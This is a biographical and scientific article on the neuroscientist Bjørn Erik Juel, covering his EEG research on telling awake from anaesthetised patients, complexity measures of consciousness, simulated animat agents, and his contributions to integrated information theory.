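# Bjørn Erik Juel: research on measuring consciousness and on integrated information theory

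## Juel's career from physics to consciousness research

Bjørn Erik Juel is a Norwegian neuroscientist who studies how to tell from brain activity whether a person is conscious. He trained first in physics and took his doctorate at the University of Oslo. For the next four years he held two half-time research posts. One was in Oslo, with a group that tests measures of consciousness on people. The other was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with the group that develops integrated information theory (IIT), a mathematical theory of what consciousness is. Since December 2023 he has led a project at a Norwegian hospital trust on dying patients who no longer respond.

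In this field, "consciousness" means having any experience at all, such as seeing a lamp or dreaming of a house. It differs from being awake and from being able to answer a question. A dreaming person is conscious in this sense while lying still with eyes shut, and much of Juel's work concerns people in roughly that position.

### Physics, neural networks and a teaching certificate

Juel's 2026 *Curriculum vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in physics from Oslo in 2010, courses in life science and philosophy the year after, and a master's degree in neuroscience in 2013. He earned the master's at the Kavli Institute for Systems Neuroscience, a brain research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim.

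His thesis, which Yasser Roudi advised, was closer to statistical physics than to clinical research. It was about restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network with one layer of units for the data, one hidden layer, and connections only between the two. These networks learn from unlabelled examples by adjusting the strengths of their connections until they generate patterns about as often as those patterns occur in the data.

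In *Investigating the Consistency and Convexity of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning*, Juel examined whether this kind of learning finds the correct connection strengths in a network. He used simulated data from networks of known design and inferred the strengths with an exact learning algorithm. The algorithm looks for the strengths that make the data most probable, but it could get stuck at a local maximum, where small changes bring no improvement even though better values exist elsewhere. Juel concluded that, for sensible starting values and a limited range of connection strengths, there is in effect only one maximum, apart from copies that differ only in the order of the parameters. In his doctorate, he again worked on inferring connections from observed activity, this time in the brains of surgical patients.

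In 2014 Juel qualified at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences as a teacher of physics, mathematics and natural science. The same year he began a doctoral post in Oslo.

### Storm's group in Oslo

His supervisor was Johan Frederik Storm, a physician by training who had been professor of physiology at Oslo since 1996 and headed its Brain Signalling group. The group's established work is on single nerve cells and small circuits, especially potassium channels, the pores in the cell membrane that help shape a neuron's firing. Human consciousness was a new subject for the group. According to the University of Oslo's *About the project*, a page from about 2015, Storm had wanted to study it for decades but had trouble finding methods and money. In 2014 the group got funding for equipment that combines transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which activates the cortex through the skull with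 a magnetic pulse, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Experiments on people were to start in 2015, so Juel joined near the beginning.

Storm's group planned to start by measuring the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which quantifies how complex the brain's response to such a pulse is. Tononi's group in Wisconsin and Marcello Massimini's group had developed the index. Tononi's laboratory was a partner of Storm's on the project before Juel became involved, and Juel's later post in Wisconsin grew out of that partnership.

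Storm had also founded the Forum for Consciousness Research in 2013, according to his University of Oslo page. It holds open talks and symposia, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave the first. Since 2016, Juel has helped organise about two of its seminars a year, for audiences of 50 to 150. One guest, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, spoke at the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters in March 2022. His talk, *What can brain science teach us about consciousness*, was open to the public.

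As a doctoral student, Juel worked on the Human Brain Project, a ten-year EU research programme that ended in 2023. He had helped to write the application in 2015. Storm's part in the project was to test and compare theory-based measures of consciousness in humans, animals and computer models. Storm does not side with any one theory. With eleven colleagues from the programme, he compared five leading theories of consciousness, and he told Science Norway, in *Why do we have consciousness?*, that the theories are "much more compatible than they appear at first glance".

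The Human Brain Project and the Research Council of Norway funded Juel's doctoral research. The council's description of one such project presents IIT alongside a rival, the global neuronal workspace model, in which consciousness depends on a network at the front and sides of the brain that broadcasts information widely. The plan was to test PCI together with a new EEG method based on connectivity, meaning how activity in one place relates to activity in another. Juel's own papers dealt with connectivity.

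Juel wrote the first of those papers, on telling awake patients from anaesthetised ones, with Storm, Luis Georg Romundstad, Frode Kolstad and Pål Gunnar Larsson of Oslo University Hospital. André Sevenius Nilsen is the co-author who appears most often after Storm in the publication list on the University of Oslo's *Bjørn Erik Juel* page. He and Juel reviewed 255 EEG-based measures of consciousness and tested whether mental effort disturbs such measures. Juel and Nadine Farnes studied volunteers on low doses of ketamine, and he and Sebastian Halder studied patients who had one half of the brain anaesthetised before surgery. Arnfinn Aamodt led the work on dreams, and Alessandro Arena led the work on rats. Ricardo Murphy built a computer model of the cortex and the thalamus, which lies beneath the cortex and relays signals to it.

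Juel defended his thesis on 25 April 2019. The University of Oslo's notice of the defence names Antti Revonsuo and Francesca Siclari as his opponents. Siclari had already published with Tononi on repeatedly waking sleepers to ask what they had just experienced, a method that Juel's colleagues also used. The web CV on Juel's site still lists the doctorate as "2020 (expected)", but that entry is out of date. The same page ends his doctoral post and starts both postdoctoral posts in 2019, and only the fuller CV gives a date for the defence.

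### Why responsiveness is a poor guide

Doctors mostly judge consciousness by behaviour, such as whether a patient squeezes a hand when asked or reacts to pain. A squeeze is good evidence that the patient is conscious, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the patient is unconscious. A conscious patient may not hear the request, understand it or want to comply, or may not have working muscles.

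In *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have been too quick to classify deep sleep and general anaesthesia as unconscious states. Behaviour and later reports can both mislead. For example, someone who has forgotten a dream and someone who did not dream may both report "nothing". People also sometimes describe experiences after coming out of these states. Juel and his colleagues acknowledge that the dispute may be partly over words.

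A study that Juel co-wrote, *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures to capture dreaming* (Bajwa et al., 2025), supports their last point. The researchers sedated 20 healthy volunteers with the anaesthetic propofol and tried 52 times to wake them and ask what they had just experienced. In 23 of those attempts, the volunteer did not wake or gave an answer too muddled to use. Of the 29 usable answers, 24 described an experience. Some of those experiences may have occurred during waking rather than during the sedation before it, and nobody knows what the other 23 attempts would have added. Even so, these results make it hard to assume by default that an unresponsive person is unconscious.

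EEG is useful here because the person being recorded doesn't have to do anything. Electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltage differences that arise when many nerve cells in the cortex are active together. The recording tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, but it shows much less precisely where the activity comes from, because the skull blurs the signal. Electrical activity from muscles in the face and neck also contaminates the recording. Juel searched such recordings for a marker of consciousness, a measurable property that differs between conscious and unconscious states.

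To test whether a marker of consciousness works, a researcher must already know who was conscious. In his thesis, Juel relied on people's own reports where he had them and otherwise on another person's judgement of their behaviour, the method a marker should improve on.

### Tononi's centre and integrated information theory

One solution would be a theory that specifies what to measure. In 2018 a grant of 38,000 Norwegian kroner from UiO:LifeScience, the University of Oslo's life science initiative, paid for Juel's research stay with Giulio Tononi in Madison. According to his *Funding & Rewards* page, he went to learn IIT's methods of causal analysis, supervised by Larissa Albantakis, one of the main developers of the theory's mathematics. He practised on small simulated agents. The stay led to a conference paper and the offer of a postdoctoral post.

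Tononi is a psychiatrist, and his Center for Sleep and Consciousness studies both subjects. In sleep research, he and Chiara Cirelli are known for the hypothesis that connections between nerve cells grow stronger over a day of learning and that sleep scales them back. The evidence comes from flies, rodents and people. According to the Cirelli-Tononi Lab's *Principal Investigator* page, Tononi's main contribution to consciousness research is IIT, and his group has also done experiments in which the integration of information broke down during deep sleep and anaesthesia.

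IIT starts from experience, whereas many theories of consciousness start from the brain and look for the process that accompanies experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), Albantakis, Juel and fourteen colleagues begin with properties that they take to be essential to every experience, which they call axioms. From each axiom they infer what a physical system must be like to have experience with that property. They call these requirements postulates and express them mathematically.

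Someone who hears a bell while looking at a lamp has one unified experience of both, rather than two separate experiences. According to integrated information theory, the physical system behind the experience must therefore also be unified, meaning that its units constrain one another's past and future states in a way that the separate parts could not. To test this, researchers divide the system on paper in every possible way and calculate how much of this causal power each division removes. The system's score is the loss from the division that removes the least. If some division removes none, the supposed system is really two systems and has no experience of its own.

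Candidate systems that overlap then compete, and only the one with the highest score counts as conscious. For the winner, the theory adds up the integrated information in all the causes and effects that its groups of units specify, and in the overlaps among them. The total is Φ (phi), the theory's measure of how conscious the system is. (The Center for Sleep and Consciousness' *Research Overview* still has the definition from 2004, in which Φ is the information that can cross a network's weakest division into two. The 2023 paper supersedes it.)

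Storm's favourite illustration is the cerebellum, the densely wired structure at the back of the brain. A person who loses it has very poor balance but remains conscious, which would be odd if consciousness depended only on complexity. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum consists of fairly separate modules, so it holds a lot of information with little integration. The explanation fits well, but it covers something neurologists already knew, and a successful new prediction would be stronger evidence for the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience, partly because they doubted that anyone could test the theory as a whole.

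### Why nobody can compute Φ for a brain

Some of that doubt is about the amount of computation Φ requires. Calculating it takes a table with one row for every state the system can be in and, in each row, the probability of every state that might come next. Six units that are either on or off have 64 possible states, and twenty have more than a million. With 300 units there are more states than atoms in the observable universe, and a human brain has some 86 billion nerve cells. The calculation must then go through all the divisions for every group of units that might be the conscious one, and the number of groups grows just as fast.

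No one has such a table for a brain either. Filling it in would mean putting the brain into each of its states and watching what happened next.

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested whether measures that need less computation could substitute for Φ. They simulated randomly connected networks of three to six units, small enough to compute Φ itself, and compared Φ with a range of substitutes. The close approximations had correlations with Φ above 0.95 but saved little computation. Among the simpler measures was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which captures how poorly a signal compresses and which researchers can calculate from an ordinary EEG. It had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the highest Φ that a network could reach. Measures of this sort were better at identifying networks with low Φ than those with high Φ.

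The authors were unsure whether any of this holds for larger systems, and a brain has far more than six units. In practice, researchers like Juel therefore look for markers that a theory such as IIT suggests, but no one can check these markers against Φ itself. Researchers have to test them on people whose state of consciousness is known by other means.

### Two half-time posts, then a hospital

Juel divided his time along the same lines from 2019 to 2023. In the Oslo half he tested EEG markers and theories of consciousness on human subjects under Storm, and in the Wisconsin half he developed and taught IIT under Tononi. The Wisconsin post was in addition to the Oslo one. On his profile page, Cirelli-Tononi Lab's *Bjørn Erik Juel, PhD*, he writes that he continues the marker work with Storm's group while his work for the centre is on theory. In January 2020 he helped run an open symposium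 on IIT in Oslo, and from 2021 he taught on a master's course in consciousness studies there.

His title in Madison differs between sources. Both of his CVs and the laboratory's profile list him as a postdoctoral researcher, which is the better-supported description, but PhilEvents' announcement, *Open symposium on scientific theories of consciousness*, lists him as an "honorary fellow" of the centre. The profile is out of date in giving the postdoctoral post as his present position, since both CVs show that it ended in 2023.

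At Wisconsin, he worked with Albantakis and Renzo Comolatti on what causes the actions of simulated agents, and with William Mayner and Tononi on how an experience comes to mean something to the one who has it. He also worked with Matteo Grasso and Jeremiah Hendren on the IIT Wiki, a set of online teaching materials.

In December 2023 Juel became senior researcher and project leader at Kongsberg Hospital, part of the Vestre Viken Health Trust, where he reports to the physician Gernot Ernst. He leads the project on whether unresponsive dying patients are still conscious, which is funded by the Research Council of Norway. Halder, whom he knows from his years in Oslo, works on it with him.

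In his 2026 CV, Juel counts 25 publications since 2013, with 819 citations. He is first author of five, second author of seven and last author of four. His breakdown by type adds up to 22 (18 peer-reviewed articles, two preprints and two theses), or 24 with two papers that journals had not yet accepted. He also talks about consciousness on Norwegian radio and in podcasts. According to his *Teaching* page, he was working in 2026 on a Norwegian textbook of consciousness science, a project led by Nilsen.

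## Doctoral research in Oslo: telling awake from anaesthetised brains by EEG

Juel's first paper dealt with the problem of patients waking during surgery without anyone noticing. *Distinguishing Anesthetized from Awake State in Patients* (Juel, Romundstad and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of about 26,000 such patients a year in the United States. Hospitals already had EEG monitors, but some patients remembered pain from operations during which the monitor had indicated deep anaesthesia. In simulations, several of these monitors also took 14 to 155 seconds to react to a change. The Oslo team wanted a faster method that didn't require cleaning the recording by hand.

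The team recorded ten patients during neck surgery in 2013, the year before Juel joined the group. The patients received propofol together with an opioid painkiller. The team lost one recording to a technical failure and left out a patient who fell asleep before the anaesthesia began, so the results come from eight people. Juel did most of the analysis.

### From one second of EEG to a label

Each recording had 25 channels, one per electrode, with 512 voltage readings a second. The method takes one second at a time and fits an autoregressive model to it. Such a model predicts the next reading in every channel from the latest readings in all of them:

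x(t) = A₁x(t−1) + A₂x(t−2) + … + A₈x(t−8) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the list of 25 voltages at time step t, and e(t) is the part of x(t) that the model does not predict. Each A is a 25-by-25 table of weights. For example, the number in row i and column j of A₁ is the weight of channel j's previous reading in the prediction for channel i. Eight steps span about 16 milliseconds.

EEG researchers usually think in terms of rhythms, so the next step converts the weights from time to frequency:

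H(f) = [I − A₁z − A₂z² − … − A₈z⁸]⁻¹, with z = e^(−2π√−1 · f/512)

The symbol f stands for a frequency in cycles per second (Hz). I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 outside the brackets means the inverse of the matrix. The complex number z expresses how far a wave of frequency f advances between two readings. The entry Hᵢⱼ(f) then gives how strongly a disturbance in channel j shows up in channel i at that frequency, including any part that travels through other channels. In its standard form, the directed transfer function (DTF) turns this into a share:

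DTFᵢⱼ(f) = |Hᵢⱼ(f)|² ÷ Σₘ |Hᵢₘ(f)|²

The vertical bars give the size of a complex number, and Σₘ sums over all 25 channels. A DTF of 0.3 means that channel j accounts for 30% of everything that arrives at channel i in the model.

DTF measures how much one channel's past helps to predict another channel, so one electrode can seem to "drive" another when both pick up the same source in the brain. Juel and colleagues wanted a number that differed between awake and anaesthetised patients, and did not claim to be measuring real connections between brain areas.

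One second is also very little data for such a model, which has 5,000 weights to estimate from 12,800 readings. Some specialists recommend much longer segments. Juel's team preferred short ones because the state of the brain may change during a long one, and they used medians throughout so that a few bad seconds would have little effect on the results.

For each of the 600 ordered pairs of channels, they took the median DTF across the alpha band (8–12 Hz) and then its logarithm. To classify a patient, the algorithm fits two bell curves to each pair's values from the other patients, one for their awake periods and one for their anaesthetised periods. It calculates how probable the new patient's value is under each curve, multiplies the probabilities across all pairs, and picks the state with the larger product. The label can change every second, but the new patient's values are medians over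 the latest five seconds of EEG.

The anaesthetist supplied the correct answers. A patient counted as anaesthetised after losing verbal contact and no longer responding to their own name.

The difference between the two states was visible by eye. In awake patients, electrodes near the midline at the back of the head had a strong apparent influence on the others, while those at the sides had less. Under propofol, the apparent influence became almost even across the electrodes, and the awake pattern returned abruptly when the patient began to talk again.

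### What 95% accuracy means

The algorithm's labels matched the anaesthetist's 95.9% of the time. However, labelling every second "anaesthetised" would have scored more than 90%, because the recordings covered a median of 2 hours 43 minutes under anaesthesia and only six minutes awake beforehand and three afterwards. Sensitivity, here the share of awake seconds that the algorithm labelled "awake", is more informative, and it was also 95.9%. It fell to 87.4% when the team used only the eight channels that differed most reliably. That drop matters because few hospitals would attach 25 electrodes to every surgical patient.

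Juel, Romundstad and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a new approach for distinguishing anesthetized from awake state*, repeated the test on seven patients who had the same operation under sevoflurane, an anaesthetic gas whose effects on nerve cells only partly overlap with those of propofol. Accuracy was 95.1% and sensitivity 98.4%. Specificity, the share of anaesthetised seconds that the algorithm labelled correctly, was 94.8%.

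At these rates, each minute of monitoring would give about three false "awake" seconds for an anaesthetised patient and about one false "anaesthetised" second for an awake one. If a patient woke for one minute of a 148-minute anaesthesia, the median length in this study, the algorithm would correctly label about 59 of those 60 seconds "awake". It would also label about 460 seconds "awake" when the patient was anaesthetised, so only about one "awake" label in nine would be right.

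A real monitor could wait for several "awake" seconds in a row before sounding an alarm, but this would probably work less well than if the errors were scattered at random. In the 2018 data, DTF values stayed correlated for about 100 seconds, so the errors probably come in runs.

The sevoflurane figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team had adjusted the method. They switched from the alpha band to the theta band (4–8 Hz), since closing the eyes changes alpha waves and their patients had their eyes open only when awake. They also changed the cut-off. The algorithm divides the likelihood of "awake" by the sum of the likelihoods of "awake" and "anaesthetised", which gives a number between 0 and 1. The natural cut-off is 0.5, but with it the algorithm would have recognised only about 70% of the awake seconds. The team searched for the cut-off with the best combined sensitivity and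 specificity, arrived at 0.001, and reported its performance on the same seven patients, so the figures would probably be lower for new patients.

Seven patients are enough to show that the pattern changes under anaesthesia. The team swapped the "awake" and "anaesthetised" labels within patients in all 128 possible ways, and no other arrangement gave a larger difference than the true one (p = 0.016, the lowest value this test can give with seven patients). They found no significant difference between the two drugs, but with so few patients they could easily have missed one. The studies also don't show how well the method detects accidental waking, because none of the patients reported any.

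Muscle paralysis might also affect the DTF algorithm's results. It changes the readings of the bispectral index, a widely used commercial monitor, even in awake volunteers. The propofol patients had received a paralysing drug before intubation. In the sevoflurane study, the team avoided such drugs in all patients except one, but sevoflurane itself relaxes muscles. Juel and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the algorithm was partly detecting muscle relaxation, and they planned a study of paralysis without anaesthesia.

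### Dreams under anaesthesia

In the sevoflurane study, the team also asked the patients what they remembered. Two described simple dreams, but their recordings showed no awake-like pattern during the operation. They may have dreamt while waking up, or the method may not detect dreams. The difference may not matter for surgery, but a marker of consciousness has to detect dreams.

Juel, Bremnes and colleagues had already tried a more direct test in *EEG-based effective connectivity distinguishes between unresponsive states*, an unpublished manuscript from about 2017. They reanalysed recordings of healthy volunteers whom researchers in Liège had made unresponsive with propofol, xenon or ketamine. Five volunteers for each drug had usable data. Everyone in the ketamine group later described vivid dreams, and nobody in the other groups reported any experience.

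The algorithm used the surgical patients from the first study as its reference, so it had to work on different people and with different equipment. It gave the ketamine group scores similar to those of awake people. With the best cut-off, again chosen on the same data, it matched the volunteers' reports in 28 of 30 cases, counting each person once awake and once under the drug. In both errors, it labelled someone with no reported experience "conscious".

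This is the best evidence that the method detects more than responsiveness, but all the dreamers had taken ketamine and none of the others had, so the algorithm may have detected some other effect of ketamine. The two sevoflurane patients are weak evidence for this, since they had the same drug as the other patients and their dreams had no visible effect.

Juel and his collaborators ran all three tests, and it is unclear whether an independent group has tested the one-second version. In 2020 Juel and colleagues still considered its clinical use questionable. They had found that the pattern was "not always straight-forward" to reproduce elsewhere, because it could depend on choices such as the filter, sampling rate and reference electrode. EEG monitoring in general has become routine in anaesthesia, according to *Mapping general anesthesia states based on electro-encephalogram transition phases*,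 a later paper on the appearance and suppression of alpha waves. Researchers still dispute whether real-time overdose alerts improve patients' outcomes.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity and PCI

Juel's team had not chosen DTF mainly on theoretical grounds, and listed this as a limitation. Complexity measures have a clearer theoretical motivation, because according to IIT and some related ideas, a conscious brain needs differentiation, meaning many different available states, as well as integration.

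Lempel-Ziv complexity is a measure of differentiation. Researchers first turn the EEG into a string of zeros and ones, for example by writing 1 whenever a channel's amplitude is above its own average. They then measure how poorly the string compresses. A simple way is to read from left to right and cut off the shortest piece that has not come up before:

- 0000000000 becomes 0 | 00 | 000 | 0000, which is four pieces.
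- 0100011011 becomes 0 | 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11, which is six pieces.

Both strings have ten digits, but the second is more varied, so its complexity is higher. The gap grows with length. A thousand zeros give about 45 pieces, while the most varied string of a thousand digits gives about 177.

An obvious weakness of the measure is that pure noise scores very high. In *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020) imagine a brain in which a separate random generator drives each nerve cell. Its signal diversity would be as high as possible, but it would have no integration, and they doubt it could be conscious.

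The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is meant to capture both properties. A researcher stimulates one small area of cortex with TMS, records the response across the scalp, and calculates how hard the pattern of responses over space and time is to compress. The pattern is easy to compress if the response stays local because the parts of the brain barely affect one another, or if they all respond in the same way. PCI is high only when the response spreads widely and differs between areas.

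PCI is typically high in people who are awake, in dreaming (REM) sleep or under ketamine anaesthesia, and low in people who are in deep sleep, in a coma or under most other anaesthetics. It is also high in locked-in patients, who are fully paralysed but conscious. But getting a single value takes special equipment, several minutes of recording and hours of analysis.

### Capacity for consciousness and richness of experience

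PCI and signal diversity usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell whether they measure the same thing. Farnes and Juel used low doses of ketamine to separate them, because people on these doses stay awake but have unusual experiences, such as seeing things they know are not real. In *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity* (2017), Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues had already found that diversity rises above its normal waking level under ketamine, LSD and psilocybin. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. As far as Farnes and colleagues knew, nobody had measured PCI in a purely psychedelic state, and they expected it to rise too.

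The team recruited 34 volunteers, but only ten completed the study, mostly because the others' responses to TMS were not clear enough. Each of the ten received 300 pulses before ketamine and 300 during a slow infusion. The team also recorded EEG without pulses, with the volunteers' eyes open and then closed. Afterwards, the volunteers rated their experiences on a questionnaire.

Contrary to the prediction, PCI did not change significantly. Lempel-Ziv complexity and two other measures of diversity rose, and the increase correlated with how altered the volunteers said their experience had been. Farnes and Juel interpret PCI as reflecting the brain's capacity to be conscious at all, and signal diversity as reflecting how rich the content of experience is at the time. Someone on a low dose of ketamine would then be no more conscious than usual, but their experience would be richer.

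With ten people, the study could have missed a small change in PCI. But *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, a later study with psilocybin, also reports higher diversity at rest and no change in the complexity of the response to TMS, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. This doesn't prove the interpretation, since a drug can make brain signals more varied in ways that have nothing to do with experience.

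Diversity was also higher when the volunteers had their eyes open, with or without ketamine. This fits the idea that diversity follows the content of experience, because a person with open eyes has more to see. It also counts against using diversity as a marker of consciousness.

Juel discussed the problem in his thesis, *Electrophysiological Markers of Consciousness* (2019). According to the University of Oslo's summary, he asked whether some property of brain activity is always present in conscious people and never in unconscious ones. Several measures accurately classified patients and volunteers as conscious or unconscious, judged against their reports or behaviour. Some apparently also separated unresponsive people who later described vivid dreams from those who did not. But when awake people closed their eyes, certain diversity measures moved towards values more typical of unconsciousness.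 This matters because the patients who most need such a test usually have their eyes shut. Juel concluded that the measures, as they stood, might not track consciousness specifically.

### Half a brain, mental effort and missing reports

Before some brain operations, doctors use the Wada test, in which they inject a fast-acting anaesthetic into the artery that supplies one half of the brain. The other half keeps working, so researchers can compare an anaesthetised hemisphere with an awake one in the same person. A good marker should drop only in the anaesthetised hemisphere.

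Halder, Juel and colleagues (2021) got less clear results from seven patients in *Changes in measures of consciousness during anaesthesia of one hemisphere (Wada test)*. The strength of the EEG rhythms and the connectivity changed on both sides, although behaviour suggested that only the injected side had lost much function. Signal diversity did not differ significantly between the hemispheres or between rest and anaesthesia, though it fell on the injected side in four of the seven patients. The team proposes that abnormal activity crosses to the healthy hemisphere through the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves, without disturbing that hemisphere's function. If so, a person's EEG can change greatly without any loss of consciousness.

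Mental effort seems to be less of a problem. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?* (Nilsen, Storm and Juel, 2024) addresses the same question as a 2019 preprint by Nilsen and Juel, in which 12 volunteers either sat passively or did a demanding memory task. PCI, signal diversity and connectivity did not change significantly. The task did affect the P3b, a brain response to an unexpected change in a pattern of sounds, so a fully conscious patient whose attention is elsewhere could have a weak P3b. The Research Council of Norway's project description lists the P3b as a candidate to compare with PCI and DTF.

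In their 2019 simulations of tiny networks, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall could compare measures with Φ itself instead of with behaviour. Two measures tracked a network's highest Φ more closely than Lempel-Ziv complexity did: an estimate of integrated information based on decoding (rank correlation 0.82) and a measure of how varied the network's states were (0.83). As one would expect from the noise example, high diversity still did not guarantee high Φ. Agreement with Φ is evidence about consciousness only if one already accepts IIT.

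In the preprint *Proposed EEG measures of consciousness* (2020), Nilsen, Juel and colleagues reviewed 255 measures from the published literature. Signal diversity and event-related potentials, the brain's responses to events such as sounds, gave the most consistent results. The researchers rated Lempel-Ziv complexity as one of the three most practical and reproducible measures.

In most of the studies, however, the researchers had never asked participants whether they had experienced anything. They had judged consciousness by behaviour and counted unresponsive people as unconscious. Lempel-Ziv complexity's good record in the review therefore comes mostly from telling responsive people from unresponsive ones.

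## Work with Tononi's group: integrated information, agents and computers

During his 2018 stay in Madison under Albantakis, Juel moved from EEG to simulated networks of at most eight units, small enough to calculate the causes of everything they did. In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues asked how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its own internal states and how much from its surroundings. On the *Sitemap* of his website, Juel describes the goal as working out when an action is the agent's own rather than forced or accidental.

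### Simulated agents that catch blocks

The agents, called animats, are three squares wide and sit at the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high. The grid's left and right edges join. One block at a time falls diagonally, and the animat has to move left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its nervous system has up to two sensors, four hidden units and two motors, each either on or off. A sensor is on while a block is directly above it.

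The two sensors have one square between them, so a block three squares wide can turn both on at once, but a block one square wide cannot. An animat with only one sensor has to work out the width from how the signal changes over time. Even an animat with two sensors needs some memory, because a single sensor reading does not show which way the block is moving.

Nobody designed the wiring. It came from simulated genomes, and in each of 30,000 generations the animats that handled more blocks correctly tended to leave more copies, with random mutations. Juel and colleagues ran this evolution 50 times under each of three conditions, with 100 animats in each run:

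| Condition | Sensors | Blocks to catch | Blocks to avoid | Runs that reached 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | size 1 | size 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | size 1 | size 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | sizes 1 and 4 | sizes 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

### Tracing an action back in time

To explain a movement, the researchers work backwards from the state of the motors. They take each combination of sensors and hidden units one step earlier and calculate how much more probable the motor state makes the state those units were actually in. In simplified form, the strength of a candidate cause x for a later state y is:

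α = min over Ψ of log₂ [p(x | y) ÷ p_Ψ(x | y)]

Here p(x | y) is the probability of x given y. Ψ is a way of splitting x and y into parts, and p_Ψ(x | y) is the probability if those parts were independent of each other. Only the split that makes the least difference is used, much as in the calculation of Φ. The combination with the highest α is the "actual cause", and α is measured in bits.

A circuit simpler than any of the animats shows how a chain forms. It has a sensor S, a hidden unit H and a motor M. M copies the previous state of H. H is on if S or H was on one step earlier, so once on, it stays on. Suppose S is on only at step 0 and M is on at step 4.

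- M is on at step 4, so H must have been on at step 3. The probability rises from 1/2 to 1, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- H is on at step 3. Three of the four possible earlier states of S and H lead to this, and H is on in two of them. The probability that H was on at step 2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives 0.415 bits. S was off at step 2 and did nothing to turn H on, so it is no part of the cause.
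- H is on at step 2 because it was on at step 1, again with 0.415 bits.
- H is on at step 1 because S was on at step 0, also with 0.415 bits.

The chain runs through the hidden unit three times before it ends at the sensor. If the motor had copied the sensor, the chain would have ended after one step.

In real animats, several units usually act together. In one example, an animat moved right at step 15, with its first motor off and its second on. The first motor was off because sensor S2 and hidden unit D had both been on at step 14 (1.415 bits). The second was on because S2 had been on while hidden units B and C were off (0.415 bits). The joint state of the two motors had the same cause as the second motor's state, with a further 0.415 bits. The other sensor was connected to both motors but did not contribute.

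The researchers divide each strength between sensors and hidden units according to how many of each are in the cause. By that rule the hidden units get about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits here, or 56%. The next step is to find what put S2, B, C and D into those states at step 14, and so on, until only sensors are left or the chain is fifteen steps long. (The paper gives the joint state of the four units as 0, 1, 0, 1, but the causes it lists imply 1, 0, 0, 1.)

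### Longer chains in harder conditions

Juel and colleagues expected hidden units to matter more in the harder conditions, and the chains were mostly consistent with this. Both for the hard task and for animats with one sensor, the chains were stronger in total, more varied and longer than in the baseline condition. The one-sensor result covers only the 11 successful runs, which is a small number, but the comparison is reasonable because nearly all the other runs also reached 80%.

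Hidden units contributed a larger share of causal strength only in the animats with one sensor. In the hard task, sensors and hidden units both contributed more, so the share stayed about the same. Contrary to the prediction, the hidden units' causal strength in the immediate causes of movement was lower in the hard task than in the baseline, although those causes involved more units. The team suggests that these animats had to sort more kinds of block with the same few movements, so each movement depended more on context. This is plausible, but they had not predicted it.

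Denser wiring alone does not seem to explain the longer chains, because the density of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, while the strength of the causes did. Unlike a wiring diagram, the method can also show that the same animat's identical movements had different causes at different times.

"Caused from within" here describes something closer to memory than to free choice. The animats are deterministic, so their wiring, starting state and sensor input fix everything they do. A long chain means that the effects of earlier input kept circulating inside the animat before it moved, as in the circuit with H. Juel and colleagues leave open whether the cause of a cause is itself a cause of the action, which philosophers dispute.

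They treat the study as a step towards a definition of agency. Under the stricter definition they discuss, an agent must set and maintain its own causal borders, and its actions must originate inside them. The study addresses only the second condition, because the researchers decided in advance which units made up the animat. It is also not evidence that animats are conscious. In a 2014 study, Albantakis had found more integrated information in animats from more complex environments, but this is relevant to consciousness only if IIT is right.

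### Juel's part in the theory

Juel is the tenth author of the 2023 paper in which Albantakis and colleagues set out IIT 4.0. The theory's five postulates all concern a system's cause–effect power, meaning its ability to make a difference and to have a difference made to it:

- Intrinsicality: the system must make a difference to itself, whatever it does to the outside world.
- Information: in its present state, it must pick out one particular cause and one particular effect.
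- Integration: it must do so as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not.
- Exclusion: it must consist of one definite set of units, no more and no fewer.
- Composition: groups of units within it must have causes and effects of their own, and these can overlap.

In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), Mayner, Juel and Tononi argue that a stimulus only triggers an experience, whose meaning comes from the system's own connections, in dreams as well as in waking perception. They propose measuring how meaningful an environment is to a system by the richness and variety of the internal structures that the environment's typical stimuli trigger.

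Juel also took part in defending the theory. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argued that Φ measures how effectively information travels across the whole of a varied network, and that Tononi had mistaken this for consciousness. If they are right, anyone who accepts IIT must accept that large power grids, gene-regulation networks, social networks and some circuit boards are conscious.

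Tononi, Boly and six colleagues, including Juel, replied in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022) that the critics had misrepresented the theory. They wrote that IIT's account of experience has "nothing to do with 'information transfer'" and that only select physical systems can support consciousness. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues describe a prediction that silent neurons still contribute to consciousness if they are able to fire, but not if something has prevented them from firing. Neurons in both cases send no signals, so a measure of information transfer would treat them alike.

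This answers the charge of mistaken identity better than it answers the objection about power grids. Whether a particular grid meets the postulates depends on a calculation that is infeasible for a system that large, and a defender of IIT would have to accept the result. In 2022, Merker and colleagues responded to the commentaries on their article, including four by IIT researchers, and stood by their critique.

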